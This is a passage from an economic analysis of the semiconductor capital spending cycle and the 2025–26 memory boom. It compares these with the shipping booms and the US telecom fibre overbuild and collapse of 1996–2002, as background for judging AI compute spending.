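Most of the extra revenue came from memory chips, whose prices rose steeply. WSTS expects memory sales to grow 345% in 2026, to $1.02tn, and sales of logic chips, which include processors, to grow 55%, to $464.5bn (IT之家, *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元*, 2026). On those figures, memory accounts for almost four-fifths of the industry's growth.

Chip-makers need new factories to make more chips but not to charge more for them. When higher prices drive sales, the accelerator effect is therefore weak, and capital spending falls as a share of sales. Memory makers planned to spend about $90bn, which is 45% of the April total but only 9% of their expected sales. The rest of the industry planned to spend about $110bn, or 14% of its sales.

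The ratio of capital spending to sales could therefore rise again without any increase in capital spending. If memory sales fell back to their 2025 level and nothing else changed, the industry would sell about $1.01tn of chips, and $200bn of capital spending would again be about 20% of sales. Van Gerven took the April figure of 19% as a hint that the industry was not heading for overcapacity. That inference is reasonable at 19%, but the further fall to 11% adds little support for it, because the fall reflects higher prices more than cautious spending.

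A writer on SemiWiki, an industry website, argued in January 2026 that capital spending was "dangerously high" and had not dropped below its long-term trend. The writer mainly blamed China, which accounted for 37% of the world's chip investment in 2025, far more than its share of the market justified. The 2025 ratio of 21% was close to the average, which gives this view some support. An industry-wide ratio can also hide overbuilding in one country or one type of chip. But much of China's spending goes into older types of chips, so an excess there would do little to relieve a shortage of AI chips.

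#### Signs of loosening

Spending was catching up with chip sales by late 2026. Worldwide chip sales rose 24% between the second and third quarters (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*), and equipment sales rose 21%. The gap between the two growth rates is much wider year on year, because chip sales had pulled far ahead earlier. Micron plans to raise its capital expenditure from about $27bn in its 2026 financial year to about $40bn in 2027 (*Fab Tracker Q226*, 2026).

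TSMC has been more careful. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Its third-quarter capital spending was $13.8bn on revenue of $46.7bn, the source of the 30% ratio given earlier, as 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026) reports. Even with this restraint, TSMC is reinvesting a larger share of its revenue than the industry normally does.

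Analysts expect TSMC's capital spending to rise in 2027, with an average estimate of $75bn and a UBS estimate of $90bn (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The company has about 25 building projects under way, including a new factory in Tainan for advanced chips that is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. Since a factory takes two to three years to build, most of the factories that chip-makers decided to build in 2026 will not produce chips before then.

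### Spending in step with sales

Over the long run, chip-makers' investment has grown about as fast as their revenue. According to SIA, American companies' sales grew 6.0% a year from 2001 to 2023, while their combined spending on research and capital equipment grew 5.9% a year. Booms and slumps made investment and revenue diverge for years at a time, but the worldwide ratio of investment to revenue always fell after its peaks, and its five-year average never exceeded 29%.

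AI spending is far above that range. The chip industry's capital spending has never exceeded 34% of its revenue in a single year. Hyperscalers were expected to spend roughly $750bn in 2026, and AI would have to earn about $2.2tn a year for that to be 34% of its revenue. In June it was earning at an annual rate of $175bn. The comparison is harsh on AI because some of the spending serves older businesses and fast growth pushes the ratio up.

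Once AI stops growing quickly, its ratio of capital spending to revenue might still end up near the chip industry's range, provided revenue has caught up with the cost of the machines by then. The one-gigawatt data centre from the previous section needs to bring in $17bn a year from the lab's customers. If its owner replaced $24bn of servers and networks every five years and the remaining $14bn of buildings and power equipment every fifteen, replacement would cost about $5.7bn a year, or a third of that revenue.

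The chip record can't show whether AI revenue will catch up with compute spending. It begins in 1980, when the industry had already been selling integrated circuits for 17 years, so it leaves out the period most like AI's present one. Chip-makers' recent revenue is also no longer independent evidence, because the money they reinvest comes increasingly from the hyperscalers and AI labs whose spending is in question. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of chip sales in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030. If the hyperscalers and labs cut back, chip-makers' revenue would fall too.

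## Why chip-makers build too much and then too little

A company that orders a chip factory during a shortage is betting on prices several years ahead. Its rivals see the same shortage and order factories too. The factories open at about the same time, the extra output pushes prices down, and the companies cut spending. Demand then grows until it uses up the surplus. By that point few new factories are under construction, so another shortage begins.

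Aasholm (2024), in *Oops, we did it again! Memory Companies Investment Strategy*, estimates that adding machines to an existing factory takes two to three quarters, while building and filling a new one takes two to three years. Aasholm argues that chip-makers would do best to order new factories in a slump, but that is when they have the least money.

### A worked example

Economists call this pattern a cobweb, after the shape it traces on a supply-and-demand chart. Suppose a memory market is in balance when makers sell 100 units at $100 each. Each unit above 100 lowers the price by $2, and each unit below 100 raises it by $2. Makers plan their next round of output as if today's price will last. Cautious makers add 4 units to the normal 100 for every $10 the price is above $100, and cut 4 for every $10 below. Eager makers add or cut 6. An accident then reduces supply to 90 units, which raises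 the price to $120.

| Round | Cautious makers: output | Price | Eager makers: output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | $120 | 90 | $120 |
| 1 | 108 | $84 | 112 | $76 |
| 2 | 94 | $113 | 86 | $129 |
| 3 | 105 | $90 | 117 | $65 |

When the price changes by $1, cautious makers change their output by 0.4 units. Each unit moves the price by $2, so every swing is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times the size of the one before, and the market settles down. Eager makers change their output by 0.6 units, so the factor is 1.2 and the swings grow. Swings shrink only if a change in price moves supply by a smaller percentage than it moves demand. The price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price, is 0.5 in this example, above the cautious makers' response of 0.4 and below the eager makers' 0.6.

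Real chip-makers cannot shrink their capacity from 112 to 86 in one round, because a finished factory remains after demand falls. A glut therefore lasts until demand catches up, which takes longer when demand grows slowly. A 12% surplus clears in about seven months if demand grows 20% a year, but takes almost four years if it grows 3%.

### What makes the swings larger

Chip-makers, like data-centre owners, keep operating at a loss because they have already paid for the plant. If a chip costs $4, of which $2.50 is for the factory and $1.50 is for materials, power and wages, it is worth making at any price above $1.50. Competitors with similar costs keep producing too.

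Makers also fear losing customers. One company's standard memory chip can replace another's, and the largest producer can spread its research and factory costs over the most chips. A company that limits its expansion during a boom may never regain its position. In December 2025, when prices were soaring, Hwang (2025), of the market-research firm Counterpoint, described memory suppliers as unwilling to give up market share.

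Chip-makers also earn most of their cash after prices have risen, when the shortage is well advanced and a new factory is still years away. Aasholm argues that pressure from analysts and short-term shareholders makes it very hard to invest earlier.

Customers also make demand harder to judge by ordering more than they need during shortages. If suppliers deliver only 60% of each order, a phone maker that needs 100 chips has a reason to order 167. Once supply recovers, the phone maker can go back to ordering 100, which cuts its orders by 40% even though phone sales have not changed. The drop is larger if it has a stockpile to use first.

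Something similar may have happened in 2026. North American cloud companies ordered extra server memory in the third quarter even after signing multi-year contracts, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. The companies may need all of it or may be guarding against a shortage, and the memory makers cannot tell which from the orders.

### Memory chips from 1985 to 2023

Memory is the most volatile part of the chip industry because its products are nearly interchangeable. The main type is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers and phones. Intel introduced the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970, but by 1984 Japanese manufacturers had reduced Intel's share of the market to about 1%. Prices then collapsed. Intel left the DRAM business in 1985 and concentrated on processors.

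Samsung had entered the business in 1983, shortly before the collapse. Its parent group's support let it keep building through the slump, so it had capacity to sell when the shortage returned in the late 1980s. It followed the rule Aasholm describes, but few of its competitors had a conglomerate's support.

Later busts removed competitors one by one. Creditors took control of South Korea's Hynix in 2001, and the conglomerate SK bought it in 2012. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009. Japan's Elpida did the same in 2012, and Micron bought it the next year and kept its Hiroshima factory running. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took 88% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

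Another bust came even with only three large producers. Demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic, and chip prices fell with it. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won ($11bn) in 2023, SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won, and Micron lost $5.8bn in its financial year. SK Hynix cut its investment by about half and Micron by more than a third, while Samsung kept its roughly level. Aasholm calculated that the three companies' combined spending fell below what they needed to maintain their existing capacity, and saw signs that capacity had been shrinking since the third quarter of 2022.

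### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Aasholm warned of a capacity shortage in May 2024, well before prices rose sharply. AI demand for high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM, made the shortage worse. Aasholm estimated that each bit of this memory takes twice the factory capacity of a bit of ordinary DRAM, so producing it displaces about two ordinary bits. In the first half of 2025, makers also stopped producing some older types of DRAM. Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* traces the price increases to that decision and describes their spread to all general-purpose DRAM.

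DRAM makers' revenue was $41.4bn in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that it was more than $192bn a year later. Most of the increase came from higher prices. The contract price of a common DRAM chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

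The market for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, behaved similarly. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue grew about 400% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the number of bits sold grew 14%. The price per bit therefore rose more than fourfold.

Supply will be slow to respond because Counterpoint expects the main new memory factories to start production only in 2028. Aasholm expected the cycle to peak in 2026, when a new SK Hynix plant would open and help start the next downturn. The shortage arrived as predicted, but prices were still rising at the end of 2026.

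### Do companies misjudge booms?

In the cobweb example, makers expect today's price to last. Experienced companies might know better, a possibility economists have tested mainly with data on ships. Ships, like chip factories, are expensive, slow to build and long-lived, but they are resold more often, so researchers can see what buyers were willing to pay at each point in the cycle.

Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied dry bulk carriers, which carry goods such as coal, iron ore and grain. When ships were earning a lot, second-hand prices were high and owners ordered many new ships. Returns were then low because the new ships competed for the same cargo. Buyers had paid as though high earnings would last much longer than they did.

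Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two errors. Shipowners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does, and they underestimate how many ships their competitors will order. When Greenwood and Hanson estimated their model, they needed both errors to account for the data.

The second error is very costly when makers are as eager as those in the cobweb example. Suppose ten of them each raise output from 9 units to 11.2. A maker that ignores its rivals expects total supply to rise from 90 units to 92.2 and the price to slip from $120 to about $116. But all ten expand, so supply reaches 112 units and the price falls to $76.

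Building delays also matter, but they can restrain investment as well as raise prices. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, used second-hand sales to estimate what owners expected a ship to earn, then modelled the market under different delays. In the model, removing the delays lowered ship prices but made investment higher and more volatile. A long wait makes a company hesitate to order, since the boom may be over before its ship arrives. On this evidence, delays explain high prices during a shortage better than they explain overbuilding.

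#### The case for rational investment

Booms and busts can also occur when nobody makes a systematic mistake. A company that cannot undo an investment has good reason to wait until earnings are high enough to justify the risk. Its competitors make the same calculation, so they order at about the same time, and if demand then falls short of expectations, there is a glut. *Optimal investment timing in the dry bulk shipping sector* (2015) modelled shipowners who invest optimally in this way, using data on the largest bulk carriers from 2000 to 2013, and found that the model helped explain the industry's cycles.

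Low returns after booms are the best evidence against the view that shipowners invest rationally. If owners judged booms correctly, the ships they bought in good years should on average have earned enough to justify the risk, but Greenwood and Hanson found that buyers overpaid. A defender of rational investment could reply that financing is cheaper in good years, so investors accept lower returns.

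The error about competitors also has less support than the error about demand. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, repeated the test on container ships. It found that investors overestimated how long high earnings would last, but no statistically significant evidence that they neglected their competitors. An insignificant result in one sample does not rule out that error.

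The three large memory makers overbuilt before the bust of 2022, even though each has only two main rivals to watch and so ought to anticipate competitors better than shipowners do. Demand is harder to predict than rivals' behavior. Late in 2025 Counterpoint expected memory revenue to double to more than $400bn in 2026, and WSTS now expects $1.02tn. When specialists' forecasts are that far off, a company could invest sensibly on the information it had and still end up with far too little capacity.

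Credit shortages can also add to the swings. In *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) found that when credit became scarce, companies hurried to finish building projects that were nearly complete, raising the chance of completion in the next quarter by 6%, and started 7.5% fewer new ones. If chip-makers do the same in a slump, they add capacity to a market that already has too much and have less new capacity ready when demand recovers.

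### Whether the memory boom will end in a glut

Optimists point to the three- to five-year supply agreements that AI and cloud companies are signing with memory makers. These cover up to 70% of the makers' capacity, according to Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the agreements will moderate the cycle and that the three large makers will generate about $1.3tn of free cash flow from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. The roughly $300bn forecast for 2026 is about 65% more than they generated in the previous decade.

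The contracts are already limiting price increases. About half of the DRAM that customers buy has a contractual price ceiling, which is one reason TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise only 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. It had forecast a rise of 90% to 95% for the first quarter, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

The contracts have not yet been tested by a fall in memory prices. If prices halved, buyers would have a strong reason to renegotiate, and those short of money might have to. The main buyers are the hyperscalers and AI labs, so a fall in AI spending would weaken the contracts just when the memory makers needed them.

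High memory prices have also driven away other customers. Phone and PC shipments fell about 20%, according to TechRadar. In earlier cycles that would have helped to start a downturn, but data-centre operators have so far bought whatever memory the others gave up. As a result, memory makers now depend more on AI.

If AI spending is still growing fast when the factories due in 2028 open, it could absorb their output within months, as in the 20% case above. If spending has stalled, the memory makers will have built too much capacity, and their cash reserves will let them keep producing through a long period of low prices.

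### Memory prices inside AI spending

Higher memory prices raise the cost of a data centre without adding any computing capacity. About $25bn of Microsoft's $190bn capital expenditure outlook came from higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026). Meta raised its planned spending for 2026 by $10bn and also cited component prices. Estimates of compute growth based on these budgets will be too high unless they subtract the price increases.

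Epoch AI estimates that the companies designing the main AI chips spent $52bn on components in 2025, up from $22bn in 2024, and that high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20bn of the increase. By the end of 2025, memory made up an estimated 63% of component costs, though the true share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%.

Most of that increase came from chip designers buying much more high-bandwidth memory, not from higher prices. It came before the steepest price rises of 2026, and high-bandwidth memory was cheaper in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. The same article forecasts a sharp rise in the price of high-bandwidth memory in 2027.

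If the price doubled, component costs would rise by 63%. For a chip that sells for $100 and contains $25 of components, the ratio assumed earlier, that would add about $16. Because its margins are large, Nvidia could absorb some of this, or it could pass it on to the cloud companies.

The price rises of 2026 instead affected the ordinary memory elsewhere in the server, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out of its figures. AI agents have increased demand for this memory because they rely more on general-purpose processors. Counterpoint finds that AI data centres now have about one such processor for every two AI chips, up from one for every four. In Nvidia's latest rack, each general-purpose processor has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

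By that ratio, a rack of 72 AI chips would hold 54 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. This would cost about $820,000 at the average price in the third quarter of 2026, $1.90 per gigabit, and at most about $130,000 at the earlier price of 30 cents or less. The difference of roughly $700,000 is large even compared with the $4.5m that Carpinelli and colleagues gave as the cost of a 72-chip rack. Buyers with capped contracts will pay less than the average price.

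A memory glut would reverse the effect. Prices would fall, and data-centre owners who were still spending could buy more compute with the same capital budget. Memory makers would lose money, as they did in 2023.

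## The American telecom boom and collapse, 1996 to 2002

Memory makers can survive a glut on cash saved during the boom, but many of the American carriers that built fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s had debts and no savings.

*The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2004) puts the capital expenditure of publicly traded carriers at $47bn in 1995, $121bn in 2000 and $49bn in 2002. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates that the American telephone industry took in around $300bn in 2000. The reinvestment ratio was therefore about 40% at the peak, though it may have been closer to a third, because the two figures do not cover quite the same companies and some of the spending was abroad. If revenue stayed level, the ratio had dropped to about 16% by 2002.

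A third to 40% is close to or somewhat above the chip industry's highest ratio since 1980, which was 34%. The telecom average combines very different companies. The old regional telephone companies had millions of paying customers, while many of the new carriers had hardly any and were spending money raised from investors and lenders.

### Ten national networks

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition and required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Some new carriers planned to sell local service over those leased lines, while others laid their own long-distance fibre.

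Doms counts four companies with nationwide fibre networks in 1990 and ten in 2000. The country had 143,000 route miles of fibre in 1996 and 320,000 in 2000. A route mile is a mile of ground with cable in it, regardless of how many fibre strands the cable holds. Chicago and Minneapolis each had twenty long-distance carriers, up from about five in 1990.

It made sense for each company to build a whole network, because a network joining twenty cities can connect 190 pairs of them, while two separate ten-city networks can connect only 90 pairs in total. Companies also expected whichever finished first to win most of the customers, so they all built at once. A consultant quoted by Gerena, writing for the Richmond Fed, watched companies in Washington, D.C., lay fibre next to fibre buried a month earlier. The mayor eventually paused the digging.

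### The hundred-day claim

Ten networks could all have covered their costs if internet traffic had grown as fast as the industry believed. The usual claim was that it doubled every hundred days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year.

The claim came from UUNet, an internet carrier owned by WorldCom. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Wall Street Journal, September 2002), traced its first formal appearance to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Odlyzko pointed out in *off-topic* (2010), a message to a network engineers' mailing list, that the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in April 1998, citing Inktomi's paper. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted the capacity of its lines as traffic. WorldCom conceded that the figure had referred to capacity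 but denied any intent to mislead.

The hundred-day claim was roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought the general public online. By October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko of AT&T had estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic growth was back to about 100% a year. Their data ran to the end of 1997. Their later estimates, and the 2001 figure from Odlyzko's *Bytes and bits* (2002), are shown below beside the traffic that the hundred-day claim would have implied from the same starting point.

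| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

The estimates are rough, and Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" for annual growth of anywhere from 70% to 150%. That uncertainty hardly matters here, because by the end of 2000 the claim was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

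Simple arithmetic was enough to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko started from the 15 terabytes a month that the main American backbone carried at the end of 1994 and doubled it every three months. At that rate, each of 150 million American users would have been receiving five megabits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. According to slides by CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, most people still had modems about 180 times slower and used them for an hour a day.

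Few people checked the claims about traffic growth, partly because they had no data to check them against. The government-funded backbone published its traffic until it closed in 1995, but the private carriers that replaced it did not publish theirs. Anecdotes also seemed to confirm that any new capacity filled up at once. In May 1998 Britain's academic network, JANET, doubled its link to America and announced that afternoon use had already passed 80 of the 90 megabits a second available. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, and that the link had gone from nearly 60% full on weekdays to about a third full.

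#### A growth rate for one-tenth of the network

Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* finds that the industry also mistakenly applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the entire long-distance network, although the internet used only 10% of that network's bandwidth at the end of 1997. Telephone calls used 45% and grew 10% a year. Private lines and other business data services used the remaining 45% and grew 40% a year.

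Internet traffic, doubling annually, would grow 16-fold over the next four years, while business data would grow 3.8-fold and voice 1.5-fold. Weighting these by their starting shares gives growth in total demand of about fourfold, which is Odlyzko's figure. If internet traffic had instead doubled every hundred days, starting from a tenth of the total, it alone would have required the whole network to expand about 2,500-fold.

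### Capacity for 500 times the traffic

Odlyzko reports that long-distance carriers laid enough cable to increase the country's fibre miles fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. (Fibre miles count every strand in a cable separately.) Advances in optics increased each strand's capacity about 100-fold. Together, the new cable and better optics raised the network's potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand rose fourfold.

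Carriers laid so many strands because digging was the main cost. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) put the cost of a city network at $1m a mile or more. Even if a trench cost only $100,000 a mile and each strand added $300, a cable with 12 strands would cost $103,600 a mile and one with 96 strands would cost $128,800, about a quarter more for eight times the fibre. At those prices, a carrier that expected to need the extra strands one day would have saved money by laying them in the first trench.

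Better optical equipment then made most of those strands unnecessary. Until 1996 a strand carried one beam of light. Dense wavelength-division multiplexing sends many beams of slightly different colours down the same strand, each carrying its own data. According to Doms, the best systems had 8 channels of 2.5 gigabits a second in 1996 (20 gigabits in total) and 160 such channels in 2000 (400 gigabits). A carrier could upgrade a line mostly by replacing the equipment at its ends.

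At the top of Coffman and Odlyzko's range, traffic on all American internet backbones in December 2000 averaged a little over 100 gigabits a second. In principle, one strand of fiber with the best equipment could have carried almost four times that much. Real networks need much more capacity than that, because traffic peaks at certain hours and has to reach many places, but supply still far exceeded demand.

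Fivefold growth in fibre alone would have left little spare capacity, because demand grew fourfold. But a hundredfold gain in optics raised total capacity 500-fold, leaving the network with about 125 times as much capacity per unit of traffic as in 1997. A carrier that believed traffic was doubling every hundred days would still have expected a shortage, because that rate implied 2,500-fold growth in demand.

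#### Dark fibre and falling prices

About 5% of the fibre in the ground was active in June 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Dreazen reported 2.7% for the United States in September 2002, citing the research firm Telegeography. Both figures overstate the waste, because spare strands cost little once the trench was open. Doms warns that low use alone does not show that carriers acted irrationally.

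The price of bandwidth is better evidence of a glut. It fell by an average of 65% a year in the two years to September 2002, to about 12% of its earlier level. At that rate, revenue would have fallen 30% a year even if traffic had doubled annually, and traffic would have had to nearly triple each year to keep revenue flat. Carriers without debt could withstand falling revenue for a while, but those that owed interest on money borrowed to dig trenches could not.

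Much of the fibre also stopped short of its customers. The Seattle Times found that carriers ran out of money before they could connect buildings that were often only yards away. Too few homes and offices had fast local connections, which held down the traffic that might have filled the excess long-distance capacity.

### How Lucent and Nortel lent their customers the money

New carriers could borrow from their equipment suppliers as well as from banks and bondholders. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, was the world's largest telecom equipment maker by 1999. Tech Monitor described Lucent as the most aggressive of the suppliers that courted start-up carriers with loans, a group that also included Canada's Nortel.

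In one of these deals, Lucent gave Jato Communications of Denver a $50m credit line in early 1999 that Jato could use to buy virtually all of its network equipment, including Lucent's own products, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* (2001). Lucent also agreed to build and maintain the network. Jato would have no income to repay the loan until it found subscribers.

A supplier in Lucent's position records the equipment as sold and the customer's promise to pay as an asset. Suppose it sells equipment for $100m that cost $60m to make, and lends the customer the full price. If the customer goes bankrupt, the supplier might recover $14m from the sale of the customer's assets. That figure is based on NETtel, a carrier to which Nortel had extended $150m in credit. The highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4m, about 14 cents per dollar of that credit.

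| Event | Reported sales | Reported profit | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier ships the equipment | +$100m | +$40m | −$60m |
| Customer fails, supplier recovers $14m | 0 | −$86m | +$14m |
| Total | $100m | −$46m | −$46m |

During the boom, investors saw only the first row, in which sales and profit grow while cash falls. The sales also seemed to confirm the forecasts behind them, because carriers appeared to be buying as much equipment as traffic growth required. Nvidia's investments in its own customers raise the same doubt about whether sales reflect real demand.

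Some people at Lucent saw the danger of lending to customers early. Leslie Rogers, who ran the company's customer finance in North America, told a 1998 conference that a loan was not an investment "without repayment expectations", which shocked the sales team, according to RCR Wireless' *VENDORS UNDER CONSTRAINTS TO FUND CARRIERS*. But carriers had come to expect loans, and a supplier that refused would lose the contract to one that agreed. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001) reports that Lucent committed $5.7bn of credit to customers in 2000, about 15% of its 1999 revenue, and that Nortel's commitments were $4.1bn at the end of that year. Customers had not drawn all of this credit.

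#### When the customers failed

Winstar, which sold wireless internet links to businesses, had a $2bn financing deal with Lucent and $500m from Cisco. Cecelia Ricci, a finance professor who studied vendor financing, told eWeek that she needed about three hours with Winstar's balance sheet to conclude that the company could not survive. In April 2001 Winstar missed about $75m of interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10bn, alleging that Lucent had broken their agreement (Gregson, 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*). Lucent denied wrongdoing.

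When a carrier goes bankrupt owing money to its supplier, the supplier loses the loan and any further orders, the carrier's unused equipment may come back onto the market, and the supplier's own lenders become nervous. The credit-rating agency Moody's was watching Lucent's customer loans for this reason. According to Treasury & Risk (2002), Lucent's treasurer spent nine months of 2001 on a cash crisis, reviving the company's credit lines and its relations with banks.

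Lending to customers was legal, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued Lucent over how it recorded revenue. SEC (2004) alleged that Lucent had improperly booked about $1.15bn of revenue in its 2000 financial year, in at least ten deals where staff gave customers side agreements, credits and other incentives that the accounts did not reflect. One was a $125m software sale to Winstar. Lucent paid a $25m penalty for failing to cooperate and settled without admitting or denying the charges.

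Lucent's shares rose from $6.38 at their 1996 launch, adjusted for later splits, to $71.25 in March 2000, according to Knowledge at Wharton. By late 2002 they traded below $1. Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* traces the company's decline from revenue of $38.3bn and 153,000 staff in 1999 to $8.8bn and 29,800 in 2006, the year it merged into France's Alcatel. Lucent spun off large divisions between those years, so the collapse of its market explains only part of that decline.

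### The bankruptcies

Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables and then a network on land, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12bn of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41bn, then the largest American bankruptcy. It had also misstated its accounts by more than $7.4bn, according to Dreazen. He also lists 360networks, XO Communications, Velocita and McLeodUSA among the failures. XO failed even though it had not used supplier loans. Level 3 survived, but its shares had lost more than 95% of their value.

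Carriers as a group kept their customers. Odlyzko notes that the industry's total revenue was still rising, with wireless booming and local telephone companies stable. The crash hit the carriers' suppliers, in a severe case of the accelerator effect. Carriers' revenue grew more slowly than they had planned, and they cut spending on equipment and construction by 60% in two years. Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in all American spending on information technology in 2001.

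### What caused the overbuilding

Odlyzko blames unrealistic business plans that ignored real demand. In his account, the engineers did everything the plans required. He went further in *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010), where he argues that gullibility is the main cause of bubbles and that the authorities are among the most gullible. The Commerce Department's report is a fair example of official gullibility.

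Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) are more forgiving of the forecasters in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a Richmond Fed article. They argue that new technology and new regulation arrived together, making forecasts highly uncertain and highly inaccurate. On this view, a reasonable forecaster could have been badly wrong. That is plausible for 1996, when traffic really had been growing tenfold a year, but harder to accept for 1999, after Coffman and Odlyzko had published their estimate of traffic growth.

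Doms criticizes investment in telecom but not the technology boom in general. The Federal Reserve's economic model, which predicts investment largely from falling equipment prices, explains most of the growth in American spending on information technology up to 1998. It explains the growth in 1999 and 2000 less well, and Doms attributes part of the excess to telecom carriers and internet start-ups. Doms points to high hopes for demand, the race among carriers to finish their networks first, the low cost of adding extra fiber strands, and a large advance in optical technology, and the last three did not require anyone to be irrational.

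Others blame the government. *Who Killed Telecom*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the Federal Communications Commission crowded too many companies into the industry by giving them cheap access to the established carriers' networks. Scott Cleland, an investment analyst, told Congress much the same in *Global Crossing's Bankruptcy* (2002). This explanation fits the new local carriers, which had planned to rely on leased lines and which cut their capital spending by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002. It fits the long-distance builders less well, because they were laying their own cable and had the largest rise and fall in spending.

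It is not obvious that there were too many national networks, because carriers often swapped or leased fibre from one another, and several could count the same cable as part of their networks. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2011) separates the miles each carrier owned from the miles it shared, and finds that entry was excessive in swaps and leases but not in physical building. Doms took some network figures from company reports, so some of the apparent duplication may be shared cable. Hogendorn's result is compatible with the glut, because ten networks could be a reasonable number and still have too much capacity if each one's capacity grew a hundredfold.

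Fraud explains less of the boom than the headlines of 2002 suggested. Lucent allegedly booked revenue improperly in its 2000 financial year, when the networks were already built or under construction. Fraud hid the slowdown from investors and so probably prolonged the spending. The claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days did more damage, and it could arise without fraud, from carelessness about the difference between capacity and traffic.

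When Global Crossing planned its first Atlantic cable, it correctly assumed that demand would about double each year, but wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. The shipowners Greenwood and Hanson studied misjudged their competitors in the same way. An AI company could likewise forecast demand for computing correctly and still lose money if its competitors built for the same customers.

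### Who got the fibre, and who benefited

Spending recovered slowly. Doms expected carriers' capital expenditure to pass $55bn in 2003, still less than half its peak. American businesses as a whole spent 18% less on communications equipment at the end of 2003 than three years earlier, but because prices had fallen, they bought only about 11% less equipment.

Buyers paid very little for what the failed companies had built. ST Telemedia, a Singapore group, took 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250m in 2003. Private investors paid $25m for Iridium, a satellite-telephone company that had spent about $6bn and failed in 1999, according to Caslon Analytics. A group led by Warren Buffett put $500m into Level 3, which began buying weaker competitors. Carriers that had shed their debts in bankruptcy could charge less than those that had avoided it, and Dreazen expected this to cause more failures.

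If supply and demand were in balance in 1997, network capacity was 125 times traffic at the end of 2001. Traffic that doubled every year would have taken about seven years to fill the network. At the 40% annual growth that Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer then at WorldCom, predicted for 2003, it would have taken about fourteen.

Cheap long-distance capacity helped the internet services that came later, but probably less than people often suppose. At 2002 prices, carrying all American backbone traffic would have cost about $2bn a year, while businesses were paying roughly $15bn a year for internet connections, so even free backbones would have cut that bill by only about an eighth. Most of the cost was in local connections. Video and other heavy uses had to wait for faster lines to homes, which companies had largely not built during the boom.

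Much of the fibre from around 2000 may never have carried any traffic, because better fibre soon came on the market. The trenches kept more of their value because carriers commonly buried four conduits and pulled fibre through only one. Some carriers later pulled the newer fibre through the empty conduits without digging again.

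## What AI companies earn and how much of it they spend on compute

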